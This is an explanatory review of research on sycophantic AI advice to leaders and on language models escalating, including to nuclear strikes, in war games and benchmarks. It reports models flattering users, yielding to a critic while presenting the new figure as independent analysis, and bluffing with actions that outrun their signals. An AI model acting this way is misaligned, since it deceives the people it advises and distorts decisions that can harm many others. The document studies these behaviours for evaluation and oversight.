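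The models' written explanations make it hard to tell when they have given in to a critic. Models that changed an estimate usually worked out the new figure from the case materials, and only a minority of the explanations mentioned the critic, so the final memo would read as analysis. The inquiries into Iraq's weapons had the same difficulty with human analysts, who could sincerely deny that anyone had pressured them.

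Other business tests also found large differences between models. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) gave four models flawed instructions from managers. Some models challenged the faulty assumptions and others went along with them.

### Are newer models improving?

Some newer models are less sycophantic than older ones. In 2023, Google's models became more sycophantic with size and with training to follow instructions. After GPT-4o proved too sycophantic, OpenAI added a training reward to discourage the behaviour, according to the literature review in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026). Dubois and colleagues later found GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly less sycophantic than GPT-4o. *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of that research, suggests that targeted training may be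 the reason. The measurements are not very precise, since the choice of AI grader affected the scores almost as much as the choice between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

GPT-6 Astra had the most encouraging result. It hardly ever changed its estimate in response to the partner's opinion, but it did respond to evidence. When the case materials included signed documents supporting the company's explanation, its estimates were lower by 70 per cent of the gap. A leader needs an adviser that responds strongly to evidence and hardly at all to opinion. Citing other research, Wang warns that too much training against sycophancy can also make a model slow to accept good evidence.

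Newer models are not necessarily better at resisting pressure. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 belong to the same generation as Opus 5.5 but gave way much more often. Neither the size of a model nor the amount of reasoning it did predicted whether it would yield in both directions. Earlier research that Wang reviews found that reasoning reduces sycophancy in final answers but can also hide the remaining sycophancy behind flawed justifications. The models Wang tested also faced only one challenge each, on one kind of task, whereas a determined president would keep pushing.

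### Military yes-men

None of these experiments used a military system, but armed forces have begun to take the problem seriously. *Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) describes how sycophancy could harm an army that uses AI to plan operations and choose targets. It strengthens officers' existing biases in the short term and eventually leads the whole organisation to trust the system too much, presumably because a system that keeps agreeing with experienced officers looks reliable. Kwik, a researcher in international law, expects that designers will never completely remove the tendency and that armies will also have to train the people who use these systems.

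The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men*, which summarises the article, gives the example of an officer who wants to hear that a target is clear of civilians. The AI system confirms this, although a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing. If someone in the organisation knows about the family, this is a failure to pass on information, with the AI in the role of the frightened subordinate.

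Kwik argues that this could happen but does not document actual cases. The account fits the training mechanism well, though, and a military system could be worse than a commercial one. The Dutch army, for instance, is developing its own chatbot, DefGPT. If developers tune such a system on ratings from the officers who will use it, its raters will also be its bosses, which removes one of the main differences between the model and Prendergast's worker. The United States is also moving quickly on military AI, and Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) argues that the greater danger is worse human judgement.

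In 2026 an article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, called AI sycophancy a "severe threat". Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the article blamed the way developers train models and the human feedback they use. It warned that a flattering system could distort assessments and ignore alternatives in order to confirm a commander's existing choice. It said the danger was far greater in command, intelligence assessment and war games than in daily life.

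Lim (2026) explains in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, which runs China's armed forces, and prints nothing without authorisation. The warning is therefore good evidence of what the institution is willing to say in public, but it does not show what individual officers think or that any Chinese system has misled a commander.

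The newspaper has published much less about the human yes-men who supply the data. Xi Jinping has removed five of the six members he appointed to the commission in 2022, which gives the remaining officers a strong reason to report that their units are ready. Lim searched about 57,000 of the newspaper's articles on AI, command or party control, published from 2018 to mid-2026. Well over a hundred discussed AI alongside data integrity, but none of them connected the pressure to file false reports with the quality of the information that military AI would receive. A keyword search can miss a veiled remark, and Lim accepts that officers may see the connection but be unable to publish it.

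Even an AI that isn't sycophantic would still pass on any flattery in its sources. Lim points out that this affects some systems much more than others. A system that finds targets from sensor data does not depend on readiness reports. Systems that advise on command decisions are the most exposed because they draw on reports about readiness, supplies and personnel. These systems also seem to appeal most to a leader who distrusts his generals.

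## Does flattering AI advice make decisions worse?

Flattering advice does harm only if it changes what the person believes or does. Researchers have tested this on thousands of ordinary people, and their results conflict. People who talk to a flattering chatbot end up surer of themselves than people who talk to a franker one. But in two experiments that included a group with no adviser, people who consulted an ordinary chatbot made about the same choices as that group, or slightly better ones.

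### Surer, but no closer to the truth

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how flattery affects those who receive it. In the first two, about 1,600 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from Reddit in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each person read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds.

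People who got the flattering replies felt more in the right, by 62 and 43 per cent in the imagined quarrels and by 25 per cent in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28, 21 and 10 per cent respectively. In messages to the other person, half of the flattered group apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

Some people were told that their reply came from an AI, and others that it came from a person. People trusted the AI less, but its flattery swayed them just as much. Flattery had a stronger effect on those who thought the adviser was objective. The flattering replies were also less likely to include the view of the other person in the quarrel.

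Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that even a careful reasoner can go wrong with a flattering adviser. They adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind them, which in this version is that all three numbers are even. The player makes a guess and estimates how likely it is to be right, and a chatbot then offers another sequence that obeys the rule. The game has three rounds, and 557 people played it.

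Suppose a player guesses "even numbers that go up by 2" and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. If, for simplicity, every sequence is three even numbers from 2 to 20 in rising order, there are 120 possible sequences, and 8 of them go up by 2 each time. If the rule allows all 120, a sequence drawn at random has a 1 in 15 chance of fitting the player's guess. A player who believes the chatbot draws at random should therefore multiply the odds on the guess by 15 whenever a sequence fits it. Two fitting sequences in a row would raise the player's confidence from 50 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

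But a chatbot that picks sequences to fit the player's guess would have offered the same ones whichever of the two rules was true, so they should not have changed the player's confidence. The player's only mistake is being wrong about how the chatbot chooses sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
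| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instruction (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.1, given no special instruction, had much the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm the player's guess. A fifth group used a chatbot told to praise the player, and 11.8 per cent of them found the rule. Each group had only about a hundred players, so the gap between 5.9 and 11.8 per cent could be chance, but it may be a sign that compliments do less damage than a biased choice of evidence.

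Seven in ten of the players given random sequences still missed the rule, but they had become much less sure of their wrong answers. The size of that drop is a little uncertain, because 16 per cent of this group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of the group whose sequences fitted their guesses. The groups given fitting and contradicting sequences also differed too little in how often they found the rule to rule out chance. The stakes were low, since players earned $1.10 for about five minutes' work.

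Batista and Griffiths also prove that if 30 in 100 ideal reasoners start with the right answer and all of them consult such a chatbot, then on average 30 will have it at the end, but nearly everyone will be more confident.

Conversations with a chatbot can run far longer than three rounds. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate 100 rounds in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their model can be applied to a leader who wonders whether a neighbouring country will attack. Every morning two new reports come in, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth, and an AI adviser passes on one of them. An impartial adviser picks at random, while a flattering one picks whichever supports the opinion the leader has just expressed.

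Suppose a neighbour is going to attack, but the leader keeps saying that it won't. Each morning an adviser receives two reports and passes on one. An impartial adviser chooses at random and passes on a reassuring report on 40 per cent of mornings. A flattering adviser passes on a reassuring report whenever there is one, which is on 64 per cent of mornings (1 − 0.6²), without inventing anything. A leader who thinks the choice is random should multiply the odds against an attack by 1.5 after each reassuring report and divide them by 1.5 after each alarming one. Starting from even odds, the leader will be 99 per cent sure of peace once reassuring reports outnumber alarming ones by 12. That takes about 43 mornings with the flattering adviser, whereas with the impartial adviser the alarming reports eventually outnumber the reassuring ones.

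In the simulations, users are less stubborn and state each opinion with a probability equal to their confidence in it, so some drift towards the truth instead. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of flattery. When the chatbot always flattered and could invent facts, half the users became 99 per cent sure of something false. Even a chatbot that flattered one time in ten misled more users than an impartial one.

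Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but did not end it. Warning users also helped, mostly when the chatbot flattered heavily, because users soon notice a chatbot that always agrees. Even with both measures, a chatbot that flattered at least one time in five misled more users than an impartial one. Among warned users, a chatbot that stuck to true facts did more damage than one that made things up, probably because a biased selection of true facts is harder to spot.

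Chandra and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning could apply to Prendergast's human yes-men. But their simulations involved no real people, and the simulated user had no other source of information during the 100 rounds.

### A flatterer that still helped

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested what people choose after talking to an AI. About 1,500 people each did ten of 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, splitting money between savings and shares, or deciding how much to give a stranger. Most of the tasks involved real money. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided either straight away or after talking with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

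The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument favoured the person's leaning, and 62 per cent of the arguments it raised favoured that leaning. Yet it moved people away from their leanings. Without AI, the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how much people's choices typically vary). The chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth.

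A narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, since a person's first leaning may have been right. There is better evidence of benefit from the tasks with a correct answer, where the chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, but this gain is small and only seven of the 30 tasks were of this kind. The narrowing was statistically detectable in ten tasks, and the gap seems to have widened in one, which asked what people would pay for coffee.

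Few researchers expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 of them, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, to predict the effect of a sycophantic chatbot on these tasks. About 82 per cent thought it would push people further in the direction they already leaned. This is a reason to distrust confident predictions, in either direction, about how such advice would affect a president.

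The results for the second chatbot show that the flattery still mattered. It was 59 points more likely to raise an argument that suited the person, and 77 per cent of its arguments did. With this chatbot the gap barely narrowed, and on average people chose much as they would have without AI. It raised people's certainty more than the ordinary version did, but apparently reduced their errors less. A leader could easily mistake that extra certainty for a sign of better advice.

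Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) reported another experiment with real money, in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some talked it over with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The AI endorsed the person's plan in 87 per cent of conversations, and the human advisers in 47 per cent. Participants found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

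Participants donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could easily be due to chance. But the experiment, with 572 people including the human advisers, was too small to show that AI advice has no effect. Its results are compatible with the AI having reduced donations by as much as £10.

The AI also adapted its advice to the person. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested giving about £37 on average, almost exactly what the human advisers suggested. A government that tested a model with direct questions might therefore learn little about what it would recommend to a president in conversation.

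### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compared flattery with. Cheng and colleagues compared it with disapproval from an AI instructed to be critical but polite, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Among people who discussed real quarrels, those who were flattered rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right. The study had no group that talked to nobody, so the whole difference may have come from criticism lowering people's ratings rather than flattery raising them. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval.

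In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the more flattering chatbot had almost no effect on how far apart people's choices were, compared with no AI. But it left choices 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary chatbot did, so someone who compared only the two chatbots would have concluded that flattery drives people towards extremes.

The politics experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) fit this pattern. They involved 3,285 people and four political topics. Chatbots told to flatter or to disagree sometimes shifted people's views, but Conlon and Schwardmann, who reviewed the results, say standard models had no effect.

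A government choosing between two versions of an AI adviser needs to know how a flattering one compares with a frank one. If it is still deciding whether to have an AI adviser at all, it needs to know how having one compares with having no AI, or better still with relying on the staff it already has.

The experiments also measured different things. Cheng and colleagues mostly recorded how people felt and what they intended to do, while the other two studies recorded choices. A person can become surer of a plan without acting any differently, and Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot changed people's choices but made little difference to how confident they were that their first leaning had been in the right direction. The apologies people wrote in Cheng and colleagues' experiments come closest to measuring both attitudes and actions, though nobody had to send one.

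The most interesting difference is how much the AI told people that they did not already know. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who lean one way have usually overlooked more of the arguments on the other side, so an opposing argument is more likely to be new to them.

Suppose there are ten arguments about a plan to attack, five on each side. A leader who favours the plan has thought of four arguments for it and one against. An AI adviser raises three arguments for and two against, close to the ordinary chatbot's mix. On average, 0.6 of the supporting arguments and 1.6 of the opposing ones will be new to the leader. Although most of the AI's arguments support the plan, most of the new ones oppose it. If 77 per cent of its five arguments were supportive, as with the more flattering chatbot, the new arguments would be almost evenly balanced, with 0.8 for and 0.9 against. The leader's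 knowledge is invented, so the close match with the experiment is partly luck, but the example shows how a biased adviser can correct a more biased listener.

Some of the evidence supports this explanation. The ordinary chatbot shifted choices by 0.36 standard deviations among people who had misunderstood the task at first and by 0.19 among the others, although that difference could be chance. The share of supportive arguments also predicted the chatbot's effect on choices better than its compliments did. In the number puzzle, by contrast, the chatbot was the only source of evidence, and when it chose sequences to fit a person's guess, it never supplied evidence that could have overturned it.

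A chatbot can also do harm when it has the facts but withholds them. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students repair faulty machine-learning programs with help from two chatbots. Both were given the same information about the student's misunderstandings, but one endorsed the mistakes and the other corrected them. The students did worse with the first. The experiment is very small, but it separates the effect of a chatbot's agreement from the effect of the information it has more cleanly than the larger experiments do.

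### What carries over to leaders?

No experiment has tested what flattering AI advice does to heads of government or military commanders. The nearest evidence comes from business. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chip company Nvidia. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to their peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved.

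This suggests that seniority does not protect people from bad AI advice, but it does not establish that flattery was to blame. ChatGPT might have been optimistic about Nvidia whoever was asking. Everyone was also forecasting the same share, so the result depended on a single price movement, and the optimists would have been more accurate if the price had soared.

Leaders differ from the people in these experiments in ways that could make flattery either more or less harmful. They often begin with strong opinions, which leaves flattery less room to change what they do, but it could still change how they respond to the next warning. Suppose a president is 95 per cent confident that a war will be short, and then hears a warning that is 20 times as likely if the war will be long than if it will be short. The president's confidence should fall to 49 per cent. If a flattering adviser has already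 raised it to 99 per cent, the same warning should lower it only to 83 per cent. An experiment that recorded only the president's choice before the warning would have found no effect, even though the flattery helped to cause a failure of reception.

A dispute with another country also looks more like a quarrel than a tax calculation. The leader has a personal stake in being right, and the other side takes no part in the conversation. If an AI adviser leaves out the other side's point of view, as the flattering replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments tended to, the leader loses the information most needed to predict retaliation. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm where people's identity or pride is involved. Leaders who turn to AI because they distrust their own staff may be especially vulnerable, since they are likely to see AI advice as objective.

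The simulated users had nobody else to ask, but most leaders have a staff. In the example of the neighbour who is about to attack, if the staff also gave the leader one impartially chosen report each morning, reassuring reports would still outnumber alarming ones, but by about 8 every hundred mornings instead of 28. With two impartial reports each morning, alarming reports would outnumber reassuring ones by 12 every hundred mornings. This assumes that the leader gives every report equal weight and that the staff are not yes-men themselves.

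The effect of a flattering AI also depends on the quality of the leader's staff. A leader surrounded by yes-men has heard mainly one side, so most of what even a mildly flattering AI adds may be arguments against the plan, as in the example of the ten arguments. A leader with a good staff may already know four of the five arguments on each side. If the same AI raised three arguments for the plan and two against, it would add an average of 0.6 new arguments for and 0.4 against, pushing the leader slightly further towards the plan. If this is right, a mildly biased AI adviser would be most helpful to leaders who get poor advice from their staff.

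Flattering AI might also lead leaders to consult their staff less over time. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people took part in a three-week experiment, most of them discussing personal matters with an AI. Those who used a flattering AI became almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than it was for people who used a neutral AI. The shift seemed to come from feeling understood, with no sign that greater certainty contributed. The effect was small, and a president cannot drop the national security adviser as easily as an ordinary person can stop calling a friend, though presidents do choose whom they consult informally.

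Leaders also get little feedback that could expose a bad adviser. The students in Bo and colleagues' experiment could see performance figures for their programs, yet 71 per cent noticed no difference between the two chatbots. A president may wait years to learn whether a war was a mistake, and will never see what would have happened without it.

Rivals can make up for some of this. Opposition politicians, ambitious ministers and hostile newspapers have reasons to point out a leader's mistakes, where it is safe. A foreign rival may have a flattering adviser too, and that could make war more likely. Suppose two states are in dispute over territory, each gives itself a 50 per cent chance of winning a war for all of it, and fighting would cost each side the equivalent of a tenth of the territory. Each should then accept any settlement that gives it at least 40 per cent, so a deal is possible.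 If flattery raises both estimates to 65 per cent, each will demand at least 55 per cent, and no division can satisfy them both.

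## Do AI models lean towards escalation in a crisis?

AI models playing national leaders in war games have often escalated, sometimes as far as nuclear weapons. But the same model can be cautious in one crisis and reckless in another, and some models recommend a nuclear threat or strike nearly three times as often as others. None of the main studies has measured whether a leader with an AI adviser escalates more than a leader without one.

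### The first war games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one language model control all eight countries in an invented world for 14 simulated days. The countries, named after colours, were loosely modelled on real states, and some wanted to overturn the existing order. Each day a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. A second model summarised the consequences. The researchers ran the game ten times for each combination of five models and three starting situations: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

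The researchers scored each action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, with non-violent escalation at 12 and violence at 28. In the calm scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10 to 26 over the two weeks. All the models built up their armed forces, and none showed a statistically significant fall in escalation in any starting scenario.

In the calm world, GPT-3.5 took an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per two-week run, or 0.21 per cent of the nearly 600 actions its eight countries took. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none in any situation. A version of GPT-4 without training on human ratings took about 20 per run, and once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

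A model can score points for escalation without using violence, because milder moves also count. GPT-4 averaged 9.8 in the calm world without taking a single violent action. Rivera and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. They suggest that models may escalate because the scholarship they learned from covers how conflicts grow more than how they end, but they did not test this.

Their game also had no human players. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams as members of the National Security Council advising the president. In the game, an American carrier group near Taiwan faces many small Chinese militia boats. Each team recommends a response and sets rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the team plans for China's reaction. GPT-3.5,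 GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams playing the same game.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The newer models matched the experts less closely, GPT-4 on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine. Some of the differences were towards restraint. All three models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to use the new weapon for automatic targeting.

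When the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese boats, even though one priority was to avoid a worsening crisis. That priority came last, after protecting American lives and then the ships, which may explain the result.

The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one another, even when the researchers told them to. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change what the team recommended. A president who used one of these models to play all the advocates in Alexander George's multiple advocacy would have got very little debate.

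### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026) ran a much more detailed game, described in *AI Arms and Influence*. Two models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assesses the situation and predicts the rival's next move. It then chooses a public signal of its intentions and an action, which need not match the signal. Both sides move at the same time.

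The models choose from 30 actions. They see a description of each action but not the value Payne gave it. Pulling all forces back to their pre-crisis positions is 0, a full conventional assault is 80, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target is 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities is 1,000. Eight kinds of concession have negative values. The side that takes the higher-valued action generally gains territory, and a big enough lead wins the game. Nuclear-level actions can also escalate by mistake, by up to three steps, and only the side that made the mistake knows it was one.

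Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a game in which both sides feared a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but each time it had chosen a lesser nuclear action that an accident escalated to all-out war.

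Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation. At middle levels, which include the first use of nuclear weapons, its actions went further than its signals 70 per cent of the time. The game required separate signals and actions, which more or less invited bluffing. Still, if one AI adviser drafted both a president's public warnings and the military options, a gap like this could lead a rival to misjudge what the president would do.

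Payne reports that no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. This is slightly too strong, because 7 per cent of choices were to send forces back to their starting positions, which many people would call a withdrawal. That was the mildest action any model took, and none used any of the eight concessions available. The rules also punished concessions, since a side that made one lost ground unless its rival conceded at least as much. In 1962 Kennedy could end the Cuban missile crisis by promising not to invade Cuba and quietly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. Payne's game allows no such bargain, because one side's gain is always the other's loss. The game's design may therefore explain the lack of concessions as much as any tendency in the models does.

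The most important result concerns deadlines. In nine games, the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns. In the other twelve, the crisis had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at that point won. The table's win counts exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action value without a deadline | Average action value with a deadline |
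|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 183 | 180 |

Deadlines barely changed Claude's behaviour, but its results got much worse because GPT-5.2 played differently. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even as it lost ground, and Claude won all three of their games. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 escalated about as much as the other models, often late in the game, and beat Claude all three times. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

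An agency that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have concluded that it was cautious, perhaps too cautious. In a real crisis, where ultimatums are common, the agency might then have received very different advice. GPT-5.2's opponents made the same mistake. Near the end of one game, Gemini inferred from its rival's long record of empty threats that "Alpha is bluffing". GPT-5.2 then launched several nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. A president used to restrained advice from a model could be just as surprised.

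It is less certain that the deadline caused the change, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios from the open-ended ones. In one game with a deadline, the rival was about to launch a nuclear attack, and in another it was plotting to overthrow the government. The open-ended games were about wavering allies and rising powers. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Payne also mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline. This supports the deadline explanation, but the tournament's list of open-ended games does not include any such rounds.

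Chance could also explain the result, though this is not very likely. If deadlines made no difference and GPT-5.2's six wins fell at random among its twelve games, it would lose all four open-ended games only 3 per cent of the time. Whether the deadline or the story caused the difference, a test in only one setting would have missed how the model behaved in the other.

### Recommendations on paper

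Models seem less inclined to escalate in calmer exercises. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four exercises that students at American universities had already played. The exercises covered Greenland and the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire. For each country or organisation, the player chose one economic, one security and one political action. The models' written reasons were mostly about stability, cooperation and reducing risk.

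The models' actions still became significantly more severe in the second round. This gap between their reasons and their actions shows the risk of judging an adviser by its tone. The students also escalated, by a moderate amount. In the first round, the best model made the same choice as the students 54 per cent of the time. In the second, agreement ranged from 16 to 33 per cent, about what picking at random from three to six options would produce. However, there was only one student answer for each decision, so nobody knows how often two groups of students would have agreed.

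Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) published a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, in August. They wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend an action for a named country. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening force or using force, and the force could be conventional or nuclear. The researchers asked every question five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected about 380,000 answers.

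Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up 8 per cent of answers from ERNIE and 23 per cent from GLM. Both models are Chinese, so the developer's country does not explain the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro most often advised against any escalation, at 58 per cent, but also most often recommended nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent, a pattern that an average can hide.

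Restraint in a crisis did not carry over to other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. All eight models almost always advised countries without nuclear weapons not to build them.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A human yes-man could exploit this by asking repeatedly and passing on only the answer the leader wants. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, and an aide knows that the president wants to make one. If the aide asks ten times, there is an 89 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

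The country being advised affected the models' answers more than dramatic wording did. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

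An earlier study by some of the same researchers found a different pattern between countries. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, varying the countries to make 66,473 questions. The models often recommended less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. In the nuclear study, by contrast, the United States got the fewest nuclear recommendations of any country. Both results can be right because the studies used different questions and models, but a government cannot assume that a bias found on one subject will hold on another.

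The 2025 study also found that Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama models recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Models also differ in how often they target civilians. In 90 simulated conflicts that Drinkall (2025) ran for *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.5 strikes on civilian targets per conflict and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.9. The choice of supplier therefore affects how readily a model recommends escalation or strikes on civilian targets, and the buyer may not know how the chosen model tends to behave.

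### Turning escalation down

Users can change these tendencies quite easily. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the calm-world version of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral 7B. They first cut its temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, from 1 to almost zero, which lowered the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Telling the model to write private notes on ways to de-escalate before it acted lowered the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 per cent.

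Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. They meant their experiment to be a hard test, because they expected a small model with little safety training to escalate more than the ones Rivera and colleagues had used. But the test may have been easier than they intended, because the model's average score before any changes was 6.4, on what appears to be the same scale on which GPT-4 scored 9.8 and GPT-3.5 scored 20.9.

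A lower temperature mainly makes a model give its most likely answer more often. A model that would otherwise recommend an attack 60 per cent of the time may recommend one nearly every time. The score also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. If adding one sentence can make an adviser more peaceful, a different sentence could presumably make it more warlike.

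### Playing a leader and advising one

One objection to the war games is that they put a model in charge of a country, which nobody proposes to do. A player has to move every turn and is usually trying to win, whereas an adviser makes a recommendation that somebody can reject. GPT-5.2 has been tested in both roles. As a leader, it used nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's games with deadlines. As an adviser in the nuclear benchmark, it recommended using them in less than 2 per cent of answers. Part of the gap arises because a game gives a model many chances to use them, but at 2 per cent a turn, nuclear weapons would be used in only about one in five eleven-turn games.

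The scenarios differed too, and Payne's were dramatic. In the first-strike scenario, both leaders read that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation, and the scenario about an attempted overthrow included the statement that all options must be considered. A model trained on Cold War strategy and thrillers might well treat this language as a cue to escalate. But real crisis briefings can be alarming as well, and a useful adviser has to assess them calmly. Claude did so at first in the first-strike game. It noted that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate, with significant gaps, and opened by pulling its forces back, but it later escalated and won.

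Small samples are a more serious problem for Payne's study, which has 21 games, than for the nuclear benchmark. But the benchmark's 380,000 answers come from 151 scenarios that two people wrote, and repeating those scenarios more times does not test models on situations the writers did not think of.

The GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models in Wang's audit experiment are newer than any that played these games, and they may behave better or worse. These results give no reason to assume steady improvement. GPT-4 was much calmer than GPT-3.5 in Rivera and colleagues' game, but in the game about Taiwan, GPT-4o matched the experts on fewer actions than either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Older models can stay in use after better ones appear, because a government has to approve each version for secret work. Drinkall notes that GPT-4o received top-secret clearance in January 2025.

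Given these objections, the war games are a poor guide to how often an AI adviser would recommend war, but they still show that a model's behaviour can change sharply with the setting.

### What would a test of advice look like?

A test of AI advice needs to include a human decision-maker, because the same adviser can make one leader less likely to use force and another more likely. Suppose an AI recommends force in 20 per cent of crises, whatever the president thinks, and the president follows its advice half the time when they disagree. A hawkish president who would use force in 40 crises out of 100 without the AI would use it in 30 with the AI. A cautious president would go from 10 to 15. Both effects will be smaller if the AI tends to agree with its user.

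The researchers could give experienced officials an invented crisis and randomly assign them a human staff, an AI adviser or both. They would run each crisis with and without a deadline, which would separate the two explanations for GPT-5.2's behaviour. They would also decide in advance whether the rival was really about to attack, and hide this from all participants.

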